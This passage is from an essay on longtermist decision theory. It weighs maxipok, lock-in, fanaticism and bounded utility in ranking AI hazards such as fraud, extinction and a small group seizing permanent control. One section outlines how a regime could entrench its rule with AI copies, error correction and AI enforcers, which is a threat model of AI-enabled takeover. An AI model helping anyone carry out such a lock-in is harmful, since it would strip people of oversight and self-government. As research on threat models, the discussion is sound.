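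They compare an action $x$ with a baseline $b$ in which people waste the time or money. Let $P_x$ and $P_b$ be the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case, and let $K_x$ and $K_b$ be the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the action is worth

$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The left-hand term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand term, which Maxipok leaves out, is its trajectory impact, the gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives.

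MacAskill and Assadi show how this can go wrong with an invented case. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would also make every surviving future 5% less valuable, permanently. If an ordinary surviving future scores 100, the options compare as follows:

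| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 100% |
| Value of the future, given survival | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The world government has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5. It is the better choice under maxipok, although it makes the future worse on average. A world government that made the future 5% less valuable would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

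The result depends on the government protecting people only in this century. A permanent government would presumably go on suppressing bioweapons. In Thorstad's Simple Model, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% in every century raises the value of the future from 99 centuries to 999. A 5% loss would hardly matter next to that gain, so Maxipok would give the right answer. The case still shows that Maxipok can fail, but not that an actual world government would be a bad choice.

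### Why maxipok needs Dichotomy

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nothing could make all surviving futures 5% worse. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that almost every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, whatever anyone does, Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, a world government can lower the average value of surviving futures by 5% only by making worthless futures about five percentage points more likely. Those futures are existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would count the loss. Bostrom himself wrote in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

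Maxipok works only if the good futures are almost equally good. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending a billion dollars on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. An action that made every future in which humanity survives 0.001% better would do about as much good. MacAskill and Assadi generously grant that differences among the good futures are too small to matter, but ask whether there is any reason to expect futures to fall into a good cluster and a bad one.

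### Would surviving civilisations converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation that achieved even 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

There is an economic argument for expecting this. People tire of spending money on themselves faster than they tire of promoting causes they believe in. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

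$$\ln x + \frac{y}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $x$ is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and $y$ the number they spend on doing good. This person cares very little about morality and spends the first million dollars selfishly. After that, each extra dollar brings more satisfaction if it goes to doing good, so someone with a billion dollars would give away 99.9% of it. If the future is rich enough, even weak moral motives could direct nearly all of its resources.

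But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. A person might want to collect as many star systems as possible, or to live as long as possible. MacAskill and Assadi add that moral motives can be mistaken, and a rich civilisation might spend its resources building endless temples to its favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

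These objections make convergence uncertain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Likewise, the chance of convergence depends on how many people in the future will aim at what is good, and nobody has much evidence about that.

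In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects the average surviving future to have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe this century would gain $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the risk.

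These figures measure the size of the problem, not what another team of specialists could do about it. MacAskill accepts that improving good futures is probably harder than preventing catastrophes, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

### Are the best futures a thousand times better?

Dichotomy could also hold without convergence if the best futures were enormously better than good ones. Suppose that some use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call valorium, produces over a thousand times as much value as most other likely uses. Compared with a future in which a civilisation fills space with valorium, any other future would be worth almost nothing, even if its inhabitants found it very pleasant.

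Some testimony suggests that the best experiences are far more intense than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness or loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. If it does, joys thousands of times greater than ordinary ones would be hard to produce.

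MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than anything people now enjoy, the three days would be worth more. They find the ten years better, or at least not clearly worse. This is weak evidence, since nobody can imagine a pleasure a thousand times greater than any they have felt, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about valorium. They also reject the idea that an upper limit on value could support Dichotomy.

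### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, the future could have an intermediate value if different groups control different parts of space. If the groups that make the best use of their resources control 30% of all resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share from 30% to 31% would increase the future's value by a thirtieth, about as much as cutting extinction risk by three percentage points.

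One commenter on the essay objects that dividing resources among a vast number of groups might support Dichotomy instead. The good and bad groups would average out, so most futures would have similar value and the main task would be to survive until the division. This argument works if the groups choose their values independently, but not if most of them descend from the few governments or companies that control advanced AI at the start, because those groups would all inherit any mistake made then.

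Uncertainty about whether futures form two clusters also supports MacAskill and Assadi's position. The world government gains one point if Dichotomy holds, because it removes the 1% risk and can't do the 5% damage, but it loses four points if Dichotomy fails. It is therefore a good choice only for someone at least 80% confident in Dichotomy, and none of the arguments above justifies that much confidence.

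A defender of maxipok could reply that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. If the best future is a thousand times better on the theory that valorium exists, that theory could dominate the calculation even at a 10% probability. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning favours a theory on which the best future is a hundred thousand times better, and then one on which it is ten billion times better. Unless the probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme theory always dominates and the expected value has no finite limit.

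### Lock-in

Maxipok might still be right if only catastrophes had lasting effects. Empires and ideologies have come and gone, so the effects of a dictatorship in this century might disappear within a few thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this instability. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and lock-in as a point after which the long-run future of some feature of society is much less uncertain.

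Past rulers died, their successors had other ideas, and their officials sometimes rebelled. A government with such AI could avoid all of this:

1. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce its constitution.
2. It stores copies in many places and uses digital error correction, so that the original survives without changes.
3. It gives the work of soldiers and police to loyal AI systems.
4. When a new problem arises, or when it suspects that the working systems have drifted from their original values, it restarts an untouched copy and asks for its judgement.

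Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it. They claim this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it requires a way to make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody has yet. They also note that some lock-ins could be good, since liberal democracy may need similar stability to survive.

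Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, adds routes that don't need a world government. People who never age could hold power indefinitely. Parents could choose the values of the children they create, and companies could do the same for their AI systems. In space, distance might make star systems so easy to defend that the first division of territory became permanent. A dictator could also make temporary power last by securing ten years in office, using them to gain twenty more, and still ruling when such AI arrived.

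*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* replies that any power on Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That is a fair correction, but a billion years is also how long people live on Earth in Bostrom's lowest estimate. Later extinction risks matter more than alien competition. If they are likely to end humanity within a few centuries, as in Thorstad's pessimistic cases, a lock-in would probably last no longer than that, and its stakes would shrink along with those of extinction.

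Extinction may also be less permanent than it seems. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. If either replacement would be as good as our civilisation, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less. The break-even probability against fraud then rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 2.5 billion, which barely affects that comparison, but the stakes of extinction relative to lock-in fall to a quarter of what they were.

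*Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation too. Hazard X is therefore a disaster for the far future only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people would expect it to be worse, but someone who thinks it impossible to predict how good distant civilisations will be can't consistently rely on that expectation, and would have to rank X by the deaths of people alive today.

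### How much of the dispute is about definitions?

Another commenter on the essay objects that most lasting lock-ins would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. On this view, people who follow maxipok should already be working to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

The answer depends partly on how large a loss counts as existential. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and says that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable thresholds. A 10% chance of a lock-in that destroys 70% of the future's value has an expected loss of 7% of that value. With a 90% threshold, maxipok gives this hazard no weight, and with a 50% threshold it treats the hazard as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. Both results are wrong, and no other threshold would fix the problem,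 because maxipok sorts outcomes into only two kinds.

For very destructive lock-ins, the dispute is mostly about terminology. Greaves argues that even a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown should count as an existential catastrophe, because so much expected value is lost when it takes power. The substantive disagreement is about milder cases, such as the world government. If the commenter is right that mild lock-ins are rare, maxipok will seldom mislead anyone. MacAskill and Assadi's hypothetical case can't show how common they are.

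The same commenter points out that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one bad result doesn't refute it. Critics need to show that people would choose better with a different rule. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* suggests looking for decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as those about the rights of digital beings or the ownership of space. This approach covers more of what matters but is much harder to apply. Rival governments can agree that nobody should die, but would find it far harder to agree on which values should last for a million years.

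### Futures worse than extinction

Maxipok also puts extinction in the same category as futures that are worse than extinction. A permanent regime might create enormous numbers of digital minds and make them suffer. Suppose extinction scores 0, a good future scores 100 and a hellish one scores −100. An action might make extinction three percentage points less likely, a good future one point more likely and a hellish future two points more likely. It would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, but it would also lower the expected score by 1.

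The possibility of hellish futures also reduces the value of survival. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a hellish future −100. If 90% of surviving futures are good and 10% are hellish, survival is worth 80 on average. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then adds 0.8 to expected value, while shifting one percentage point of probability from hellish futures to good ones adds 2.

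Many people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. MacAskill's personal estimate, from unpublished work, is that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight. In the example, a weight of 4 lowers the average value of a surviving future from 80 to 50. A weight of 10 lowers it to −10. Survival is then bad on average, so there is no long-term case for ranking extinction as a loss.

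Even then, it wouldn't follow that people should welcome extinction. With the weight of 10, replacing every surviving future with extinction would gain 10 points, while turning the hellish futures into good ones would gain 110. But the 10% is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. MacAskill expects great suffering to be rarer than missed opportunities for happiness, and he currently thinks improving good futures is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

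One commenter doubts that vast numbers of lives could be worse than nothing, because people whose lives were that bad would choose to end them. The commenter concedes that someone might still create suffering as a threat. The argument also assumes that the victims would be free to die, but a regime that designed its own digital subjects could easily deny them that choice.

### Lock-in in the ranking

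Suppose we add hazard G to the list of fraud (F), a cyberattack (C) and extinction (X). In G, a small group uses AI to take permanent control of the world. If G has probability $g$ and would destroy a share $c$ of the future's value, its expected loss is $g \times c \times L$, compared with $p \times L$ for X. G outranks X if

$$g \times c > p$$

The value of the future, $L$, appears on both sides and cancels out. Astronomical stakes therefore give no reason to rank extinction above lock-in. They raise both far above fraud: if G costs just 5% of Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives, it outranks F at any probability above 1 in 500 million. The table shows, for some invented values, how likely extinction would have to be to match G:

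| Probability of G | Share of the future's value lost | Equally bad probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

G ranks first in every row but the last if we use the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by AI, but only in the top row if we use the AI specialists' 3%. MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but a lock-in that destroys 5% of the future's value would have to be 20 times as likely as extinction to match its expected loss. If the group's rule would be worse than extinction, $c$ is greater than 1, and G can rank first even when it is less likely than extinction.

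G loses most of this advantage if only people alive today count, because the regime's billion-year duration no longer matters. Extinction would still kill 8 billion people, whereas many of those people might live tolerably under a dictatorship.

Most ordinary harms have no comparable way to affect the far future. *Persistent Path-Dependence* focuses on effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. Voice-cloning fraud can ruin its victims, but its effects don't last long enough to qualify, because later generations can still prevent fraud or compensate people for it. The same is true of a cyberattack on a hospital and of biased hiring software that an employer can replace. The effects of bias could last that long if it entered the rules of an institution that nobody could later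 change, as could the effects of disinformation that helped a would-be dictator win power just before the arrival of advanced AI.

With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, even a minute chance that fraud leads to a dictatorship would matter if nothing offset it. But fraud could as easily help prevent one, for instance by prompting governments to build better safeguards. Greaves makes the same point about helping a stranger across the road, since either helping or not helping might lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Without a reason to think one result is more likely than the other, these possibilities cancel out, and fraud is still ranked by the million life-equivalents its victims lose.

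## Must a tiny probability win whenever the stakes are large enough?

Tarsney worried that relying on a chance of 1 in 50 billion billion is fanatical. In decision theory, fanaticism is the thesis that for any finite good $x$ and any probability $p$ above zero, there is some finite good $y$ such that a chance $p$ of getting $y$ is better than getting $x$ for certain. Ranking hazards requires the corresponding thesis about losses, which is that for any finite loss $x$ and any $p$ above zero, there is some finite loss $y$ such that a chance $p$ of suffering $y$ is worse than suffering $x$ for certain.

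Ranking by expected value implies both versions if value has no limit, because $py$ exceeds $x$ whenever $y$ is larger than $x/p$. Let $x$ be the million life-equivalents lost to fraud (hazard F), and suppose that extinction (hazard X) has a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$. Extinction then ranks first if it would remove more than $10^{26}$ lives. Fanaticism implies only that some finite future would be large enough to put extinction first, not that the actual future is that large.

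### Pascal's mugging and extinction

Bostrom made this kind of reasoning look absurd in a 2009 dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous magical reward. Suppose the wallet holds $4,000, enough to save a life with bednets, and the mugger promises to save $10^{21}$ lives. If the victim thinks there is a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance that the mugger is honest, handing over the wallet saves ten lives in expectation. If the victim lowers the chance to 1 in $10^{30}$, the mugger can raise his offer to $10^{31}$ lives.

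Fanaticism is about payoffs that grow while their probability stays fixed. Pointing out that a mugger's bigger promises are less believable therefore doesn't refute it, though it does give the victim a reason to keep the wallet if their confidence falls faster than the offer rises.

The case for preventing extinction can look similar. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses Bostrom's 2003 estimates to give an example in which lowering existential risk by 1 in $10^{24}$ would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. Someone who chose to lower the risk would almost certainly have let 100,000 people die without preventing an existential catastrophe.

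The case for reducing extinction risk differs from the mugger's offer in important ways. On most forecasts, a single donation has a tiny effect on the probability of extinction, but the probability itself is not tiny. Nobody can raise the estimated size of the future just to win an argument, as the mugger raises his offer. The mugger also has no evidence except his word.

Good evidence wouldn't entirely remove the difficulty. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the expert's estimate could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so nobody can tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. People can therefore reasonably distrust particular long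 shots even if fanaticism is true.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that avoiding fanaticism has a price as well. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. His next ticket is worth 100 years and works with a probability of $0.999^2$. Every trade multiplies the payoff by ten and makes it 0.1% less likely:

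| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 90% |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | 37% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10{,}000}$ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

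Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it favours the last ticket over the first, which is what fanaticism means here. A theory is timid if, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The remaining option is to accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

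No theory can avoid all of these. If a theory isn't timid, then for every ticket there is a better one that is only slightly less likely to work, and enough of these slight drops make the probability arbitrarily low. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Smaller steps don't help, because even if each trade lowers the probability by one part in a billion, a timid theory must reach a point where no larger prize makes up for the next drop.

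The same chain of reasoning applies to losses. A 99.9% chance of losing ten million lives seems worse than losing one million for certain, and similar steps lead to the conclusion that a tiny chance of a vast loss is also worse than losing one million for certain.

The chain is much less convincing when applied to extinction, however, because it needs losses far larger than any estimate of how many lives the future could hold. If it starts from a million lives and multiplies the loss by ten at each step, it reaches Bostrom's largest estimate, $10^{52}$ lives, after 46 steps, when the probability is still above 95%. If it instead goes from a certain loss of a million lives to a one in a million chance of losing $10^{16}$, with the probability still falling by 0.1% at each step, each step can raise the loss by only about 0.17%. Someone could reject those modest trades without being timid in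 Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Wilkinson admits in *In defence of fanaticism* that a critic may refuse one of the trades, and so adds other arguments, including one about scale. Suppose a charity would give up saving one person for a one in a billion chance of saving a large enough number, but would never give up saving 1,000 people for a one in a billion chance of saving more. If the numbers of people in the first choice are multiplied by 1,000, the charity refuses the gamble, although the odds and the ratio of people saved are the same.

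A view that rejects fanaticism could be consistent by always preferring a certain benefit, however small, to a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge one. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. For example, a 30% chance of saving a trillion people might be no better than a 30.0001% chance of curing one headache. Wilkinson finds both this result and inconsistency harder to believe than fanaticism.

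He next argues that if extra value counts for less in a world that already contains a lot of it, whether to take a long shot today can depend on how many people led happy lives in ancient Egypt. Critics can avoid this by holding that fixed facts about the past make no difference, but they then face a problem when they are uncertain about the past.

Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose a donor's uncertainty about the total value of the world spans about a billion lives. Saving one person for certain raises the chance that the total exceeds any given amount by roughly one in a billion. A one in a million chance of an enormous gain raises it by up to one in a million. If the uncertainty has the right shape, the gamble is at least as likely as the certain rescue to push the total past any given amount, and more likely to push it past some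 amounts. Such an option stochastically dominates its rival, and hardly any decision theorist denies that it is better.

So the donor must prefer the long shot, but also knows that after years of archaeology it would seem no better than the safe option, whatever the digging revealed. Someone who denies fanaticism must therefore make a judgement that they know they would reverse if they learned more.

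Wilkinson also thinks our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is good evidence that people neglect a 1% chance when they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence that they are wrong to neglect a chance of 1 in $10^{20}$.

### Who would want the rescue boat?

Kowalczyk's own argument for fanaticism is simpler and more persuasive. A volcano threatens two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. A rescue boat can certainly reach the small island but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. If the boat heads for the small island, each of the five people has a 3 in 15 chance of being saved. If it heads for the large one, each has a 4 in 15 chance, so everyone should want it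 to go there. Learning the names shouldn't change which choice is better, since it doesn't change how many people each choice would save in any given weather. The reasoning works for any chance above zero of reaching the large island, if enough people are on it.

If fraud would kill a million people chosen at random, the same reasoning puts the break-even probability of extinction at 1 in 8,000, counting only people alive today. If the probability of extinction is one in a million, preventing the fraud would be better for everyone. Kowalczyk limits the argument to rescues, so it doesn't count people who may never exist.

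In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers a more general argument that does count them. It relies on the principle that two options are equally good if every possible person has the same prospects under both. Tarsney rejects this principle using a case in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years and people have time to build only one of two starships. Design 1 works only if a physical theory that implies the universe is full of other civilisations is true. Design 2 works only if a rival theory that implies humanity is almost certainly alone is true. The theories are equally likely, and no individual's prospects depend on the choice.

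Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, because Design 1 could fail in the universe where nobody else exists. If he is right, the probability that the world as a whole turns out well can matter even when no one's own prospects change. Many people share this concern about extinction, which gives them a reason to resist the argument for fanaticism.

### Gambles better than all their prizes

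Some gambles cause serious trouble for fanaticism. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

which is infinite, though every possible prize is finite. The usual answer is that money matters less to people the more they have. But this doesn't help a fanatic, who can always find a prize good enough to make up for its improbability. Tarsney constructs a game in which a 1 in 4 chance of the second prize is better than the first prize for certain, a 1 in 8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. The game is then better than every prize it could pay.

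A fanatic can lose out badly as a result. Suppose she chooses between two such games, and the first pays a better prize on every sequence of tosses. If she picks the first, she will see her prize and may then swap it for a fresh game that is slightly worse than either of the first two. She knows she would swap, because the fresh game is better than any prize. So she picks the second game at the start, and is certain to end up with less than if she had picked the first and kept her prize.

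Tarsney considers this a strong argument against fanaticism, though he admits that a fanatic could accept the loss as a misfortune rather than a sign of irrationality. The argument also depends on games with infinitely many prizes and no best one. A list of AI hazards contains no such games, so a fanatic could say that the problem arises only in infinite cases and leave the ranking as it is.

Russell uses similar games to show that this reply has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas argue for fanaticism partly from the idea that events in a distant galaxy, which nobody can affect, shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose game W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and games X and Y (this X isn't the hazard) each create one life fewer at every step. W is clearly better than X or Y, so if distant events make no difference, playing W both here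 and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

But an extra coin flip can link the games. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. On tails, X and Y swap numbers. X and Y keep their original probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. The two pairs are therefore equally good, which is a contradiction. Either distant events can matter, or creating more lives far away can't always make up for losing some here.

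Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley has a similar flaw. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever people later learned, then it is no better now. Russell proves that this assumption, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is *false*. Restricting the principles to finite cases can repair both arguments, but Russell sees no obvious reason why a principle should hold only in those cases.

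Kowalczyk replies that finite and infinite collections often obey different rules. A finite collection has more members than any part of it, yet the whole numbers can be paired one to one with the square numbers, which are only some of them. Nobody concludes that ordinary counting is therefore wrong. This is a fair defence of fanaticism in finite cases, but it weakens the claim that fanaticism follows from simple, universal principles. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

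### Why a complete ban goes in circles

Someone might respond by rejecting fanaticism altogether. Tarsney points out that they would have to reject it for small *differences* in probability as well as for small probabilities. A donor to AI safety might lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9999%. Neither probability is tiny, but giving up a certain benefit for the difference between them looks just as fanatical as paying the mugger.

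Tarsney proves that a ban this broad leads to circular preferences. Suppose a planner would always rather save one more life for certain than prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of any loss, however large. A programme has 1,000 equally likely results, each of which saves 1,000 people. The planner can then make these changes:

1. Save one more person in every result, but 1,000 fewer in result 1. By the planner's rule, this is an improvement.
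2. Save one more person in every result, but 1,000 fewer in result 2. This is another improvement.
3. Do the same for each of the other 998 results.

After a thousand improvements, every result has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so the planner is back at the original programme and must consider it better than itself. With a stricter threshold, such as one in a billion, the same thing happens after more steps.

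A person can still resist fanaticism, and refuse to pay the mugger, by putting a limit on value or ignoring very unlikely outcomes. But Tarsney shows that the standard versions of both approaches sometimes give great weight to a small change in a substantial risk, which is the kind of change AI safety work aims for.

### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney concludes that rational people can differ, a view he calls constrained permissivism. It can be rational to refuse a long shot however large the prize, to follow expected value through any finite list of choices, or to leave some extreme trade-offs undecided. He rules out only fanaticism without exception and a complete ban on fanaticism.

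This would give very little guidance if it ended there, but Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world narrows the options. He assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all lives, past ones included. People are unsure of that total by at least billions of lives, and by far more if animals count. By the same reasoning as in the Indus Valley case, a small chance of an astronomical gain stochastically dominates a certain gain if its probability is greater than roughly

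$$\frac{\text{certain gain}}{\text{range of uncertainty}}$$

Suppose someone can remove one hazard, either fraud or extinction. Removing fraud saves a million life-equivalents for certain. For extinction to come first at a probability of one in a million, the uncertainty must span about $10^{12}$ lives, which is plausible if past animals count. At a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$, it must span about $10^{26}$ lives, which is much harder to believe. Wilkinson would object that the ancient past shouldn't affect the decision, but Tarsney accepts that it can.

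| Position | Extinction at 1 in a million | Extinction at 1 in $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, $10^{16}$ future lives | Extinction first, by a factor of 10,000 | Fraud first |
| Expected value, $10^{52}$ future lives | Extinction first | Extinction first, by a factor of $10^{26}$ |
| Fanaticism without expected value | Extinction first if the future is large enough | Extinction first if the future is large enough |
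| Timid theory | Depends on where its limit lies | Fraud first, unless its limit is extremely remote |
| Theory without transitivity | May give no consistent order | May give no consistent order |
| Constrained permissivism | Extinction first if background uncertainty is large enough, otherwise either order | Either order, unless background uncertainty is enormous |

If extinction would prevent $10^{16}$ future lives and its probability is 1 in $10^{20}$, the expected loss is a ten-thousandth of a life. Even someone who ranks strictly by expected value would then put fraud first. Fanaticism therefore affects the order mainly for people whose count of future lives includes settlers in space or simulated minds.

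Their view could also make extreme demands in everyday life. Tarsney points out that anyone might be carrying a new disease that causes them no symptoms but could wipe out humanity. If a large enough future is at stake, maximising expected value might require people to give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work every day. A permissivist can refuse to live like that and still rank extinction by AI above fraud, because most forecasters think such an extinction is far more likely than one in a million.

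## What happens to the ranking if value has an upper limit?

A tiny probability of extinction can outrank fraud only if extinction would destroy something enormously valuable. Bounded utility measures value on a scale with an upper limit, so extra lives eventually add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call it perhaps the most natural explanation for timidity, which means refusing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a bigger prize, however big.

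Many people have intuitions that imply an upper limit on value. In their Forethought essay against maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives in peace. They suggest that no future is so good that people should give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who agrees and ranks by expected value must think the best possible future is at most a thousand times as good as the utopia. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory also imply bounded utility.

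An analyst could put an upper limit on either the loss from each hazard or the total value of the world. These two limits produce different rankings.

### A limit on each loss

Suppose no hazard can count for more than $K$ life-equivalents. Fraud (hazard F) is far below the limit and still counts for a million. Extinction (hazard X) counts for $K$ if the future would have held at least that many lives, so the break-even probability is

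$$b = \frac{10^{6}}{K}$$

The size of the future no longer affects $b$. If $K$ is $10^{10}$, $b$ is 1 in 10,000, close to the 1 in 8,000 that came from counting only people alive today. If $K$ is $10^{12}$, $b$ is 1 in a million, whether the future would hold $10^{16}$ lives or $10^{52}$.

This limit stops extinction from outranking ordinary harms when its probability is very small, but not at most published forecasts. With $K$ at $10^{10}$, the superforecasters' 0.38% still makes the expected loss from extinction 38 times that from fraud, and LeCun's upper bound of 0.01% makes the two equal. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million puts extinction last with either value of $K$.

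The limit also removes distinctions that seem important. A permanent dictatorship that destroyed 5% of $10^{16}$ future lives would destroy $5 \times 10^{14}$ lives, which is above both limits, so it would count the same as extinction. If $K$ is $10^{10}$, two disasters that each destroy $10^{10}$ lives count for twice as much as one disaster that destroys $2 \times 10^{10}$. The analyst can change the total by deciding what counts as one disaster. Expected utility theory avoids this problem by assigning a value to each whole outcome instead of to each loss.

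### A limit on the total

Let $T$ be the number of lives ever lived, past and future, and suppose they are all equally good. A simple bounded measure of the world's value is

$$U = 1 - e^{-T/K}$$

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Take $K$ as $10^{12}$, with $10^{11}$ past lives, about the number of humans born so far. Humanity has a 20% chance of an early end, with almost no further lives, and otherwise goes on to have $10^{16}$.

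1. If humanity ends early, $U$ is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 0.095. If it survives, $U$ is 1 to more than 4,000 decimal places. Extinction therefore costs 0.905.
2. If humanity ends early, losing a million life-equivalents to fraud lowers $U$ by $0.905 \times 10^{-6}$. If humanity survives, the same fraud lowers $U$ by practically nothing.
3. The expected loss from fraud is therefore $0.2 \times 0.905 \times 10^{-6}$.

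Dividing this by the cost of extinction gives

$$b = \frac{0.2 \times 0.905 \times 10^{-6}}{0.905} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

or 2 in 10 million. In general, $b$ is the chance of an early end multiplied by $10^{6}/K$:

| $K$ | Limit on each loss | Limit on the total, 20% chance of an early end | Limit on the total, 1% chance of an early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
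| $10^{12}$ | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 million |

A limit on total value therefore doesn't necessarily move ordinary harms up the ranking. It reduces the loss from extinction, but it also reduces the loss from fraud, because fraud hardly changes the total value of a world that will be close to the limit anyway. Tarsney similarly argues that someone with bounded utility who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish is likely to prefer even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to saving a life.

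The effect grows as the future looks safer. If the chance of an early end were 1 in 10,000, $b$ would be 1 in 10 billion, the same as with no limit. Extinction by AI is one of the ways humanity could end early, so with $K$ at $10^{12}$, AI extinction outranks fraud if it makes up more than a millionth of the total risk of an early end.

### Objections to the limit

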